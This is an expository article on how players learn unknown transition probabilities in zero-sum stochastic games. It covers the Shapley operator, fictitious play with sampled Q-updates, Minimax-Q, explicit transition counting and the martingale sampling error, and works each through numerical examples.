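# Learning unknown transition probabilities in zero-sum stochastic games: exploration rates and stochastic approximation error

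## Zero-sum stochastic games and what the players do not know

A zero-sum stochastic game, or Markov game, is a model of two players with opposed interests whose choices affect both what they earn now and which situation they face next. Shapley (1953) defined the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game. Matrix games are the special case with one situation and no future. An example is matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Markov decision processes, the standard model of one agent acting in a random environment, are the special case with one player.

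Most of the classical theory assumes that both players know every payoff and probability. Researchers who study learning in games drop that assumption and look for rules that let players learn to play well from what they observe during the game.

### The model and a small example

The game has a finite set of states, and each player has a finite set of actions. At every stage, both players see the current state s and simultaneously choose actions, which together form the joint action a. Player 1 receives the payoff r(s,a), player 2 receives −r(s,a), and the next state is s' with transition probability p(s'|s,a). Play continues forever. Each player tries to maximize their expected sum of discounted payoffs, where a payoff k stages ahead is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

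Here is a small case, adapted from the first example that Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, works through. There are three states. In Won, player 1 receives 1 at every stage for ever. In Lost she receives 0 for ever. Play starts in Open, where player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right:

| In state Open | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | payoff 0; stay in Open with probability q, otherwise go to Lost | payoff 1; go to Won |
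| Bottom | payoff 1; go to Won | payoff 0; go to Lost |

In Renault's version, q is 1. With γ = 3/4, reaching Won is worth 1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 4 to player 1, including the payoff from the stage that takes her there.

A strategy can depend on the whole history of play, but a stationary strategy depends only on the current state, with one fixed probability distribution over actions for each state. Shapley proved that in discounted games both players have optimal stationary strategies. This can fail when the players care about their long-run average payoff instead. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, describes a three-state example called the Big Match, in which one player has no optimal strategy and needs complicated history-dependent strategies even to come close to the value.

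### The Q-function, the stage game and the minimax value

Suppose for a moment that the players know v(s'), the worth to player 1 of being in each state s'. Then the joint action a in state s is worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) v(s').

The table of these numbers is the Q-function. For a fixed state s, it gives a matrix with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2, called the stage game at s. Its minimax value, val[Q(s,·)], is the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee by randomising over rows, even against an opponent who knows her probabilities. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2 can hold her average payoff to that same value. The value of a state is the minimax value of its stage game, v(s) = val[Q(s,·)], so the entries of each stage game depend on the values of other stage games.

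In the example, the stage game at Open has entries 4 (Top, Right), 4 (Bottom, Left) and 0 (Bottom, Right). The Top-Left entry is z = ¾·q·v, since the current payoff is 0 and play continues with probability q. Player 1 protects herself by choosing Top with the probability x that makes both columns equally good for player 2, so zx + 4(1−x) = 4x. Hence x = 4/(8−z) and the value of the game is 16/(8−z). This value must equal v, so v = 16/(8 − ¾qv).

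For q = 1, v = 8/3 and player 1 plays Top two thirds of the time. (Renault multiplies all payoffs by 1−γ and gets 1/(1+√(1−γ)), here 2/3, which is the same value rescaled.) For q = ½, v is about 2.23 and player 1 plays Top about 56 percent of the time.

So good play depends on q, and a wrong guess can substantially reduce a player's payoff. If q is ½ but player 1 acts as if it were 1, choosing Top two thirds of the time, player 2 can hold her to about 1.78 by playing Left at every visit. That is a fifth less than she could have secured.

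The value at q = ½ is (32 − 8√10)/3, which is irrational even though all the inputs are rational. Vrieze gives another example. A matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value. Because a stochastic game may not, no finite sequence of ordinary arithmetic operations solves stochastic games exactly in general, and their values have to be approximated.

### The Shapley operator

Shapley's method of approximation is to guess and correct. Take any table Q, right or wrong, find the minimax value of each of its stage games, and build a new table from those:

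(FQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) val[Q(s',·)].

The map F is the Shapley operator. Shapley wrote it for the state values v, but the equivalent version for Q-entries suits learners better. In the example with q = 1, if the Top-Left entry starts at 0 and the other entries are correct, applying F repeatedly changes that entry to 1.5, then 1.85, 1.95 and 1.98, approaching the correct value of 2.

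It works from any starting table because F brings any two tables closer together. Suppose Q and Q′ differ by at most d in every entry. Player 1 can take her best mixture for the stage game in Q′ and use it in the corresponding stage game in Q, and her guarantee drops by at most d. The same holds with the tables swapped, so the two minimax values differ by at most d. F then averages such differences over the possible next states, which cannot make them larger than d, and multiplies the result by γ. Hence

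max |FQ − FQ′| ≤ γ · max |Q − Q′|.

Kalogiannis's lecture notes, *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (2021), present the 1953 proof in its original form, in which there is no discount factor but the game stops after each stage with some positive probability. The distance shrinks by a factor of one minus the smallest such probability. Discounted games are a special case, as Vrieze points out. For example, γ = 3/4 is equivalent to a one-in-four chance that play ends after each stage.

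F has exactly one fixed point, because applying F to two different fixed points would bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Applying F repeatedly converges to this point from any start, with the error after n rounds falling at least as fast as γⁿ. For γ = 0.99, this guarantees that the error falls by a factor of 100 in about 460 rounds. The fixed point gives the true value of every state. If both players use optimal mixed strategies for the fixed point's stage game in each state, the result is a stationary Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

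The equilibrium value is unique, but the equilibrium strategies need not be. If player 1 has a second copy of Top with identical payoffs and transitions, she can split the probability of Top between the copies however she likes. Learning results therefore guarantee convergence to the unique correct Q-function and to some equilibrium strategy.

### Three levels of information

Applying the Shapley operator requires knowing r and p, and also that the game is zero-sum, because the minimax value assumes that the opponent's objective is the opposite of the player's. In *Independent learning in stochastic games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) assume that players never know the opponent's objective, and they distinguish three settings by what other information a player has.

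- The player knows her own payoff function and the transition probabilities, and sees the opponent's actions. All she has to learn is how the opponent plays.
- She knows neither payoffs nor transition probabilities, but after each move she sees her own payoff, the opponent's action and the next state. She is a model-free learner. She can still keep a Q-table over joint actions and correct one entry per move.
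- She sees only the state and her own payoff. Such a payoff-based learner cannot tell which column of the stage game came up, so she can only keep estimates for her own actions. She may not even know that an opponent exists.

*Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) mainly studies model-free learners who see the opponent's actions.

In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) study payoff-based learners and prove convergence to approximate equilibrium when both players use their learning rule. Each player keeps two running evaluations of her actions, a fast one that reacts to observed payoffs and a slow one that approximates the long-run values. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) considers a harder setting where only one player follows the learning rule.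 The opponent knows the game and the learner's algorithm in advance, sees the learner's actions, and can change strategy at any time, while the learner never sees the opponent's actions.

*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) studies a fourth setting, the reverse of the third, in which the learner sees the opponent's actions but no payoffs. In symmetric zero-sum games, where neither side has a built-in advantage, the learner can force a draw by copying the opponent's actions in a suitable local way, without knowing the transition probabilities. This result depends heavily on the symmetry, which makes a draw the fair outcome. In a lopsided game like the example above, a learner without payoffs could not tell which states to aim for.

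### Why an opponent who also learns is harder

If player 2 commits to a stationary strategy, player 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Let σ(j|s) be the probability that player 2 plays j in state s. Player 1's action i then earns Σⱼ σ(j|s) r(s,i,j) on average and leads to s' with probability Σⱼ σ(j|s) p(s'|s,i,j). Vrieze proves that she cannot do better than solve this process, and Neyman states the same equivalence in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. It doesn't matter that she doesn't know the probabilities at first, because they stay fixed and old observations remain good evidence.

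Once player 2 learns too, σ changes, and so do the averaged payoffs and transitions. In the example with q = 1, if he plays Left 90 percent of the time, Bottom is worth 3.6 to her and sticking with Top only about 1.23. If he shifts to playing Left 30 percent of the time, Bottom falls to 1.2 and Top rises to about 3.61. Her earlier experience would now lead her to the wrong action, even though the rules of the game are the same. Once she switches to Top, he has a reason to change his play again.

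Sayin and colleagues identify two further difficulties. First, the stage game at one state depends on the estimated values of other states, so the players are not repeating one fixed matrix game, and the convergence theorems for repeated matrix games do not carry over directly. Second, each player estimates the value of a state as the best she can do against the strategy she currently attributes to her opponent, and the two estimates need not sum to zero. In matching pennies, for example, suppose player 1 wins if the coins match and each player believes the other will show heads. Player 1 expects to win by showing heads and player 2 by showing tails, so both expect +1 and the estimates sum to 2.

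These inflated values then enter the Q-tables of the states that lead there, so the stage games the players think they are playing are no longer zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues note that no learning rule that ignores the opponent's objective converges to equilibrium in every general-sum game. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader result of the same kind for any dynamics that meet a minimal set of conditions. Convergence in zero-sum stochastic games therefore needs its own proof, which has to show that the two players' Q-tables sum to zero in the limit.

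### Running averages: stochastic approximation and fictitious play

The basic tool for learning under noise is the running average. Suppose the players of the example restart from Open whenever they reach Won or Lost, and want to estimate q. Each time they play Top and Left, they record xₖ = 1 if the game stayed in Open and 0 if it went to Lost. Instead of storing the whole list they can keep one number m and update it:

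mₖ₊₁ = mₖ + (1/(k+1)) · (xₖ − mₖ).

Each update moves the estimate toward the new observation by a fraction 1/(k+1) of the gap between them. This fraction is the step size. After k observations, mₖ is their average. If q is ½, the typical error after 100 observations is 0.05, which would shift the computed value of Open by about 0.03. After 10,000 observations, both numbers are ten times smaller.

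Now split the observation into truth and noise, xₖ = q + ωₖ. Each update then pulls m towards q and adds a random shove. The shoves wash out because they have no preferred direction. In symbols,

E[ωₖ | everything that happened before observation k] = 0.

A random error with this property is called a martingale difference. The condition is weaker than independence. For example, if a gambler doubles her stake after every loss on a fair coin, the size of her bets depends on the past, but her expected gain on the next toss is still zero. Learners in a stochastic game need the weaker condition because their errors are not independent. Their state, actions and current estimates all depend on earlier random outcomes. But given the state and joint action, the next state is drawn from p(·|s,a) regardless of the history, so the expected error is zero.

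Stochastic approximation extends the idea from estimating an average to solving an equation x = F(x) when one sees F only through noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ · (F(xₖ) − xₖ + ωₖ).

For the running average, F is a constant, q. For a model-free learner, x is her whole Q-table and F is closely related to the Shapley operator. The noise arises because she uses the value of the one next state she observed, whereas the exact formula averages over all possible next states. The convergence arguments rest on a classical lemma, quoted by Ozdaglar and colleagues, that weighted averages of martingale differences with bounded variance go to zero with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

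Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 for a repeated two-player matrix game, originally as a process that one player could run through in her head. Each player tracks the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, using the same update as above with the observed action in place of xₖ. In every round, each plays a best response to those frequencies, as if the opponent were drawing actions from them. This assumption is false while both players are adapting, but Robinson proved, also in 1951, that in zero-sum games the recorded frequencies still converge to an equilibrium. If two players repeated the stage game at Open for q = 1, with its entries fixed at 2, 4, 4 and 0, each would see the other's frequency of the first action settle at two thirds, although both choose a single action in every round. Shapley gave a counterexample in 1964 showing that convergence can fail outside zero-sum games.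 It can also fail in games with several states. Sayin and colleagues cite a game with long-run average payoffs, two states and two actions per player, in which a version of fictitious play need not reach a stationary equilibrium.

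## How one observed transition updates a player's estimates

Sayin and colleagues' learning rule for stochastic games combines fictitious play, which lets a player learn how her opponent behaves, with stochastic approximation, which lets her average out noise. Each player runs fictitious play separately in every state, using her current estimate of that state's stage game as the payoff matrix. After every move, she corrects a small part of that estimate. Both players follow the same rule, so describing player 1 is enough.

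### What a player stores and how she chooses

Player 1 keeps two tables. The first holds her beliefs σ̂(j|s), the probability she currently gives to player 2 choosing action j in state s. The second holds Q̂(s,a), her estimate of the Q-function for each state s and joint action a. Both tables can start with arbitrary numbers. She also counts how often she has visited each state and how often each joint action has occurred there, because these counts determine the step sizes.

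When the game reaches state s, she takes the estimated stage game Q̂(s,·), weights each column by the probability she gives it, and adds up each row. Then she plays the row with the highest total, which is her best response to her own belief. If rows tie, any of them will do. The highest total is also her estimate of what the state is worth:

v̂(s) = maxᵢ Σⱼ σ̂(j|s) Q̂(s,i,j).

In the state Open from the earlier example, with γ = 3/4, suppose player 1 estimates the Top-Left entry at 1 and the other three entries correctly, with Top-Right at 4, Bottom-Left at 4 and Bottom-Right at 0. She believes that player 2 plays Left with probability 0.4. Her estimated expected value is 0.4·1 + 0.6·4 = 2.8 for Top and 0.4·4 + 0.6·0 = 1.6 for Bottom, so she plays Top, and v̂(Open) is 2.8.

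This is more than the minimax value of the same matrix, which is 16/7, or about 2.29. The estimate v̂ can never fall below the minimax value of Q̂, because if she believes she knows player 2's mixture, she expects her best response to earn at least what she could guarantee without knowing it. So v̂ overestimates the minimax value unless her belief is an optimal strategy for player 2 in that matrix. But the calculation takes only a few multiplications and a comparison, and she doesn't need to know player 2's objective.

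Sayin and colleagues also consider a variant in which a player values a state at the average payoff under her beliefs about both players' strategies, including her own. If the players' Q-tables initially summed to zero, they would continue to do so, and convergence would be much easier to prove. Sayin and colleagues set this variant aside as unnatural because a player would have to form beliefs about her own behavior.

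Once player 2 has moved, player 1 sees his action j and corrects her belief for the current state:

σ̂(·|s) ← σ̂(·|s) + α · (eⱼ − σ̂(·|s)),

where eⱼ is the list with a 1 for action j and a 0 for every other action. If player 2 chose Left in the example and α is 1/4, her belief in Left rises from 0.4 to 0.55. Her beliefs about other states stay as they were.

The step size α shrinks as the number of visits to s grows and does not depend directly on how long the game has been running. As Ozdaglar and colleagues explain, a player who has seen a state only a few times therefore gives a lot of weight to what she just saw there, even late in the game.

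### The correction when the player knows the model

Now suppose that player 1 knows the payoffs r and the transition probabilities p. After a visit to s she corrects the whole stage game at s:

Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + β · [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) v̂(s') − Q̂(s,a) ], for every joint action a.

The first two terms in the bracket are the target, a new estimate of a's value based on her current estimates for the next states. The whole bracket is the gap between the target and the old entry, and β is the fraction of that gap she closes.

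This rule is close to Shapley's operator, but Ozdaglar and colleagues list three differences. Shapley's operator corrects all states at once, closes the whole gap (β = 1), and uses the minimax value of the next state where this rule uses v̂. The last difference is the one that complicates a proof, because the argument that Shapley's operator shrinks distances depends on the minimax value.

In the example, suppose the chance q of staying in Open after Top and Left is ½. Lost is worth 0, so the target for Top-Left is 0 + ¾·(½·2.8 + ½·0) = 1.05. With β = 0.1, the entry goes from 1 to 1.005. Player 1 can make this correction even if nobody has ever played Top and Left, because p gives the probability of each next state.

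### One transition in place of the average

A model-free learner cannot calculate the sum over next states. But after each move the game itself draws one next state with exactly the probabilities she is missing. She waits to see which state it is, and uses the value of that state in place of the average:

Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + β · [ r + γ v̂(s') − Q̂(s,a) ].

Here r is the payoff she received, a is the joint action the players chose, and s' is the state the game reached. She corrects only the entry for (s,a), and β shrinks as this pair occurs more often. The idea comes from Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single agent in an unknown environment. If player 2 had only one action, the rule would be Q-learning.

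In Open, player 1 chose Top, player 2 chose Left, and the payoff was 0. If the game stays in Open, her target is ¾·2.8 = 2.1 and the entry rises from 1 to 1.11. If the game moves to Lost, the target is 0 and the entry falls to 0.9. With q = ½ the two outcomes are equally likely, so the updated entry averages 1.005, the same value that the player who knows the model got.

The averages agree in any game because v̂ is fixed before the game draws s'. If v̂ is badly wrong, the player still gets an unbiased sample of a wrong target, and the target improves as v̂ does.

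(One small convention matters when the game stays in the same state. The rule takes v̂ from the estimates that she held when she moved. That is why the target above uses 2.8, although her revised belief in Left would already lower the value of Open to 2.35.)

The order of events in stage k is as follows, with sₖ for the current state and aₖ for the joint action.

| Event | What player 1 learns | What she changes |
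|---|---|---|
| The game arrives in sₖ | the state | one entry, Q̂(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁), for the pair that led here |
| She moves | nothing yet | nothing |
| Player 2's move becomes visible | his action and her own payoff | σ̂(·\|sₖ), her belief for this state |
| The game arrives in sₖ₊₁ | the next state | one entry, Q̂(sₖ, aₖ) |

The player updates her belief immediately, but she can update the Q-entry only after she observes the next state. She usually plays the best response, but with a small probability ε she plays a random action so that she tries every action. The correction is just as good after a random action, because her reason for choosing an action doesn't affect the next state.

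A second round in Open shows how the two tables interact. After the first round, the game is still in Open, her belief in Left is 0.55, and the Top-Left entry is 1.11. Top is worth 2.41 to her and Bottom 2.2, so she plays Top again. If player 2 plays Left again and the game stays in Open, her target is ¾·2.41 = 1.81, and with β = 0.1 the entry rises to 1.18. With α = 1/5, her belief in Left rises to 0.64. Top is now worth 2.20 and Bottom 2.56, so she switches to Bottom. The Top-Left entry rose in both rounds, which on its own would favor Top, but the change in her belief about player 2 had a larger effect.

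A player who doesn't know the model learns about only one joint action from each visit to a state. In the game that Sayin and colleagues simulate, with three states and four actions per player, a player who knows the model corrects 16 entries per stage, while a model-free learner corrects one. The sampled next state also adds noise to that correction. In their simulation, the value estimates approach the minimax values in both versions, but more slowly and less smoothly in the model-free one.

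### An example with a 70 percent chance

Transition probabilities affect a model-free learner only through the average of the next-state values she encounters, and her tables do not contain them.

Consider one joint action in one state, with payoff 0 and γ = 0.8. With probability 0.7 it leads to a good state worth 5, and with probability 0.3 to a bad state worth −5. Assume for now that she has these two values right. The true entry is

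0.8 · (0.7·5 − 0.3·5) = 1.6.

Each target she sees is either 4, after a move to the good state, or −4, after a move to the bad state, and never 1.6. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 0, uses step sizes 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and sees a move to the good state, then the bad state, then the good state.

| Visit | Next state | Target | Step size | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 4 | 1/2 | 0 + ½·(4 − 0) = 2 |
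| 2 | bad | −4 | 1/3 | 2 + ⅓·(−4 − 2) = 0 |
| 3 | good | 4 | 1/4 | 0 + ¼·(4 − 0) = 1 |

The result is the average of 0, 4, −4 and 4, so these step sizes give her starting guess of 0 the same weight as each observation. With step sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the first step would have replaced the guess entirely, and the estimates would have been 4, 0 and 4/3.

Three transitions are too few to get close to 1.6. A good outcome is 2.4 above the true entry and a bad one is 5.6 below it. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors are 0.7·2.4 = 1.68 and −0.3·5.6 = −1.68, so the expected error is zero and the errors are martingale differences. The number of visits she needs depends on their variance, which is 13.44 here. If she used a step size of 1 at every visit, her estimate would jump between 4 and −4 forever instead of averaging the outcomes.

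Suppose that after many visits her estimate has settled at 1.6. This value could come from a 70% chance of moving to a state worth 5 and a 30% chance of moving to one worth −5, from a certain move to a state worth 2, or from an immediate payoff of 1.6 and nothing afterwards. She cannot distinguish these cases using the table, but she doesn't need to in order to choose an action, since her best response depends only on the Q-entries and her belief.

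The difference shows when her estimate of another state's value changes. Suppose she learns, by playing elsewhere, that the bad state is worth 0. The entry should then be 0.8·0.7·5 = 2.8, but she can't calculate that from 1.6 because she never recorded how often the bad state came up. She has to go through the same transition many more times, until the new targets outweigh the old ones.

### Counting the transitions instead

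The obvious alternative is to write the frequencies down. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, do this. Each player records, for every state s and joint action a, how often the pair occurred and where it led:

P̂(s'|s,a) = (number of times that a in s led to s') / (number of times that a occurred in s).

She also averages the payoffs she received after each pair to get an estimate r̂(s,a). This handles noisy payoffs, which Baudin and Laraki allow as long as the noise has mean zero. Sayin and colleagues point out that their analysis also covers random disturbances of the payoffs, since the Q-update averages them together with the next-state values. The counting player then plugs the estimates into the formula for the stage game as if they described the real game.

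In the example, after good, bad, good, her estimate of the chance of the good state is 2/3. The plug-in value is 0.8·(⅔·5 − ⅓·5) = 4/3, exactly what the Q-update gives with steps 1, 1/2 and 1/3. This is no accident. With step size 1/n at the n-th visit, the Q-entry is the plain average of all its past targets. If the next-state values v never change, one can sort the targets by next state:

(1/n) Σₖ [ rₖ + γ v(s'ₖ) ] = r̂ + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s') v(s').

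The left side is the sampled Q-update after n visits, and the right side is the counting estimate. As long as the next-state values are fixed, the two players compute the same number from the same data.

During learning, however, the state values change. Suppose again that after the third visit both players find out that the bad state is worth 0. The counting player recalculates at once and gets 0.8·⅔·5 = 2.67, while the Q-entry stays at 1.33 until the next visit. If the fourth visit leads to the good state, the Q-entry becomes the average of 4, −4, 4 and 4, which is 2. The counting player now estimates the chance of the good state as 3/4 and gets 3, compared with the correct value of 2.8.

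The Q-entry is behind because the −4 from the second visit is still in the average, although nobody believes in it any more. In general, with 1/n steps, the sampled estimate differs from the counting estimate by

(γ/n) Σₖ [ vₖ(s'ₖ) − v(s'ₖ) ],

where vₖ is the value she used at visit k and v is her present one. If the values settle down, this difference goes to zero and both methods end at the same place. It can take a while. If the first 1,000 visits used next-state values that were too high by 5, the entry is still too high by 0.4 after 10,000 visits. Step sizes larger than 1/n would forget the old values faster, but they would also average the noise less well.

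Explicit counting does not get rid of old values altogether. In Baudin and Laraki's full procedure, a player keeps one value u(s) per state instead of a Q-table. At every stage she moves each u(s) a small step toward her expected payoff in the estimated stage game at s if both players mixed their actions according to their recorded frequencies, plus a small bonus for randomizing. (The procedure also multiplies payoffs by 1−γ, which only changes the units.) So u is a running average that still contains old estimates. The frequencies P̂, however, depend only on the observed transitions, so wrong early values cannot distort them.

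She also updates u(s) for every state at every stage, including those she is not in. A player with only a Q-table cannot do this, because she needs an observed next state to compute a target. Baudin and Laraki's players choose actions by a smooth best response, a random draw in which actions that look better are more likely, and the procedure provably leads to approximate equilibrium in zero-sum games. Comparing their work with that of Sayin and colleagues, they write that not estimating the model explicitly "may or may not be an advantage depending on the context."

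Other work also learns an explicit model of the game. R-Max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds an approximate version of the game from experience. Where the player has too little data, it assumes the highest possible payoff, which encourages her to explore poorly known states. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) treats the transition table and payoff distributions as unknowns to be learned, in games that two players repeat over many fixed-length episodes.

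### Memory and computation

The clearest argument for leaving out the transition probabilities is that it saves memory. Suppose there are |S| states and each player has m actions, so there are m² joint actions per state.

| Stored by one player | Model-free fictitious play | Counting transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Transition counts | none | \|S\|² · m² |
| Average payoffs | none | \|S\| · m² |
| Q-entries | \|S\| · m² | none |
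| State values | none (calculated when needed) | \|S\| |
| Action frequencies | \|S\| · m (opponent's) | 2 · \|S\| · m (both players') |

The model-free player also stores visit counts, which add at most |S|·m² + |S| numbers. In the small game that Sayin and colleagues simulate, a Q-table has 48 entries and a transition table has 144, a difference too small to matter. With 1,000 states and ten actions per player, the Q-table has 100,000 entries and the transition table has 100 million.

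The gap is often much smaller in practice, because a counting player only has to store transitions that have happened. If each joint action can lead to at most five states, she needs at most 500,000 counts. Baudin and Laraki stress that their continuation values need one number per state, while a Q-table needs one per state and joint action. That is correct for the values alone, but the estimates P̂ and r̂ that go with them take more room than the Q-table they replace.

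The two methods also need different amounts of arithmetic. For one correction, a Q-learner uses only the stage game at the next state, which takes about a hundred multiplications in the large game. A counting player who refreshes every state value at every stage goes through the whole transition table each time. She could refresh less often and use the time saved to spread better values through the game without waiting for new transitions. Which method is better depends on whether the player is limited more by the number of moves or by the calculation she can do between them.

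In very large games, even a Q-table is impractical, so *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) replaces it with a function that has trainable parameters. Updating these parameters after one transition also changes the estimates for other states, whereas a table update corrects only one entry.

### Minimax-Q

The sampled update was not new in 2020. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, carried it over from Q-learning to zero-sum stochastic games, and called the step "straightforward, though seemingly novel." He named the result Minimax-Q. After each transition, the player corrects one entry:

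Q(s,a) ← (1−α) · Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ V(s')).

This is the same correction as before, rearranged, with Littman's α in the role of β. The two methods differ in how they value the next state. Sayin and colleagues' player uses what she can earn against the opponent she has observed, while Littman's player uses what she can guarantee against any opponent, so V(s) is the minimax value of her current stage game at s.

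To find it, she solves a linear program, which is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. She looks for the largest number v and a set of action probabilities π such that

Σᵢ π(i) Q(s,i,j) ≥ v for every action j of the opponent.

The solution gives her the new V(s) and the strategy she plays in s from then on. For rock, paper, scissors, it gives each action probability one third, and v = 0. She keeps no beliefs about the opponent, but she has to see his actions to know which entry to correct.

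Littman tested the method on a small soccer game. Two players move on a grid of 4 by 5 squares, choosing at the same time between four directions and standing still. Whoever carries the ball into the right goal scores a point, and γ is 0.9. An attacker who always makes the same move in the same situation is easy to block, so good play has to be random. Littman trained two players with Minimax-Q for a million steps, one against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same kind. He then did the same with ordinary Q-learning, whose table ignores the opponent's actions. All four beat a random player more than 99 percent of the time. Their results against two stronger opponents were very different:

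| Training | Games won against a hand-written player | Games won against a challenger trained to beat this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, against random | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, against itself | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, against random | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, against itself | 76.3% | 0.0% |

Littman froze each learned policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it. The important result is that the Q-learning policies won no games against these challengers. Q-learning produces a fixed action for each state, and in this game every fixed attack has a perfect defense, which the challengers found. One Q-learning policy had won 76.3 percent of its games against the hand-written player, but only because it happened to contain a defense that stopped that player completely. The two Minimax-Q policies were much harder to exploit. They still lost more often than they won against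 their challengers, whereas an optimal policy would at least break even because the game is symmetric. Littman concluded that a million steps had not been enough for them to converge.

Littman's step sizes may have been part of the reason. He used the same α in all states and multiplied it by 0.9999954 after every step, so it fell from 1 to 0.01 over the run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard conditions under which Minimax-Q converges: the player keeps trying every state and joint action, the step sizes add up to infinity, and their squares have a finite sum. Littman's step sizes never add up to more than about 217,000, however long the run. The rule of Sayin and colleagues avoids a related problem by using counts, so an entry that has rarely come up keeps a large step size.

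In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not find a convergence proof for Minimax-Q in 1994. He says that he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out general conditions for convergence, which Minimax-Q turned out to meet.

He already saw the linear program as a weak point, because the player solves a new one at every step and needs very many steps. He suggested approximate solutions or iterative methods, since the programs change only slowly from one step to the next. Fictitious play is one such iterative method, and in a stochastic game each visit to a state can serve as another iteration. Sayin and colleagues trace the idea of replacing the linear programs this way to Vrieze and Tijs in 1982. Baudin and Laraki point out that the 1982 procedure was a method of calculation, which works through a series of matrices and has no current state in which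 anyone has to move.

Minimax-Q's other restriction is that it assumes the game is zero-sum. The constraint "for every action j" makes sense as a forecast only if player 2 wants to keep player 1's payoff low. A player who uses v̂ does not need this assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also notes that Minimax-Q plays the equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit. For example, if player 2 keeps choosing Left 90 percent of the time in Open with q = 1, a Minimax-Q player with the correct Q-table gets only the equilibrium value, 8/3, while a player who has learned by fictitious play chooses Bottom and gets 3.6.

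## The sampling error and the step sizes that average it out

A model-free player updates a Q-entry using the value of the single next state that the game drew. In the 70 percent example, this gave her targets of 4 and −4, although the correct entry was 1.6. Her estimate still converges to 1.6 if the errors average to zero and she uses suitable step sizes.

### Three parts of one target

Adding and subtracting the same terms splits her target into three pieces:

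r + γ v̂(s') = (FQ̂)(s,a) + e(s,a) + ω.

F is the Shapley operator, so (FQ̂)(s,a) is the target that Shapley's method would compute from her current table. The tracking error is

e(s,a) = γ Σₓ p(x|s,a) · ( v̂(x) − val[Q̂(x,·)] ),

where x runs over the possible next states. It arises because she values a state by her best response to her beliefs, while Shapley's method uses the minimax value. The sampling error is

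ω = γ v̂(s') − γ Σₓ p(x|s,a) v̂(x),

which compares the state that came up with the average over all the states that could have come up.

Sayin and colleagues use this split in their convergence proof. In the first round of play in Open, with q = ½, the player valued Open at 2.8, and the minimax value of her estimated stage game was 2.29. The target for Top and Left then splits as follows.

| | The game stays in Open | The game moves to Lost |
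|---|---|---|
| Shapley target | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tracking error | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Sampling error ω | +1.05 | −1.05 |
| Target she uses | 2.10 | 0 |

The sampling error is by far the larger of the two errors, but it changes sign from one visit to the next, whereas the tracking error always has the same sign because v̂ cannot fall below the minimax value of the same table. If v̂(Open) stayed 0.5 above the minimax value, the Top-Left entry would settle at 1.05 instead of the correct 0.84, and more visits would not help. No choice of β averages the tracking error away. It disappears only if the player's beliefs catch up with her Q-table, so the value estimates have to change more slowly than the beliefs.

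### Why the sampling error has mean zero

Fix everything that has happened up to and including the players' moves in the current stage. The state s, the joint action a and the table v̂ are then known numbers, and the only thing still open is the next state. The game draws x with probability p(x|s,a), so the expected value of γ v̂(s') is γ Σₓ p(x|s,a) v̂(x). This is exactly the number that the definition of ω subtracts. Hence

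E[ω | everything before the draw] = 0,

and the sampling errors are martingale differences.

The argument holds only if the players choose a before the draw and v̂ is also fixed before the draw. The rules of the game guarantee the first condition, but a careless learner could violate the second. In the 70 percent example, where the good state is worth 5 and the bad state −5, suppose the player raises the value of whichever state she has just reached by 0.5 before computing her target. Her targets become 4.4 and −3.6, so her errors relative to 1.6 are 2.8 and −5.2. Their average is 0.7·2.8 − 0.3·5.2 = 0.4, so her entry would settle 0.4 too high.

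Revising her belief about player 2 first does not cause this problem. She sees his action before the draw, so a value that takes it into account is still fixed by then. In Open, she could have used the revised value 2.35 instead of 2.8, and the sampling error would have been ±0.88, again with mean zero.

The errors depend on each other, as martingale differences may. In the second round she valued Open at 2.41, and ω was +0.90 or −0.90, whereas before it had been ±1.05.

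The variance also has to be bounded. Sayin and colleagues show that the Q-estimates end up no larger in size than the largest absolute payoff divided by 1−γ, wherever they started. If every entry is at most M in size, a new target is at most the largest absolute payoff plus γM, so an M above that limit keeps shrinking. With γ = 0.8 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the limit is 5, so the example's states worth 5 and −5 have the most extreme values possible in such a game. The sampled values γ v̂(s') lie between −4 and 4, so their variance is at most 16. The example's ω, which is 2.4 or −5.6, has a variance of 13.44, close to this maximum.

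The upper bound on the variance of the sampling error rises quickly with γ. With payoffs of at most 1, the bound is about 9,800 at γ = 0.99. A joint action that always leads to the same state has no sampling error.

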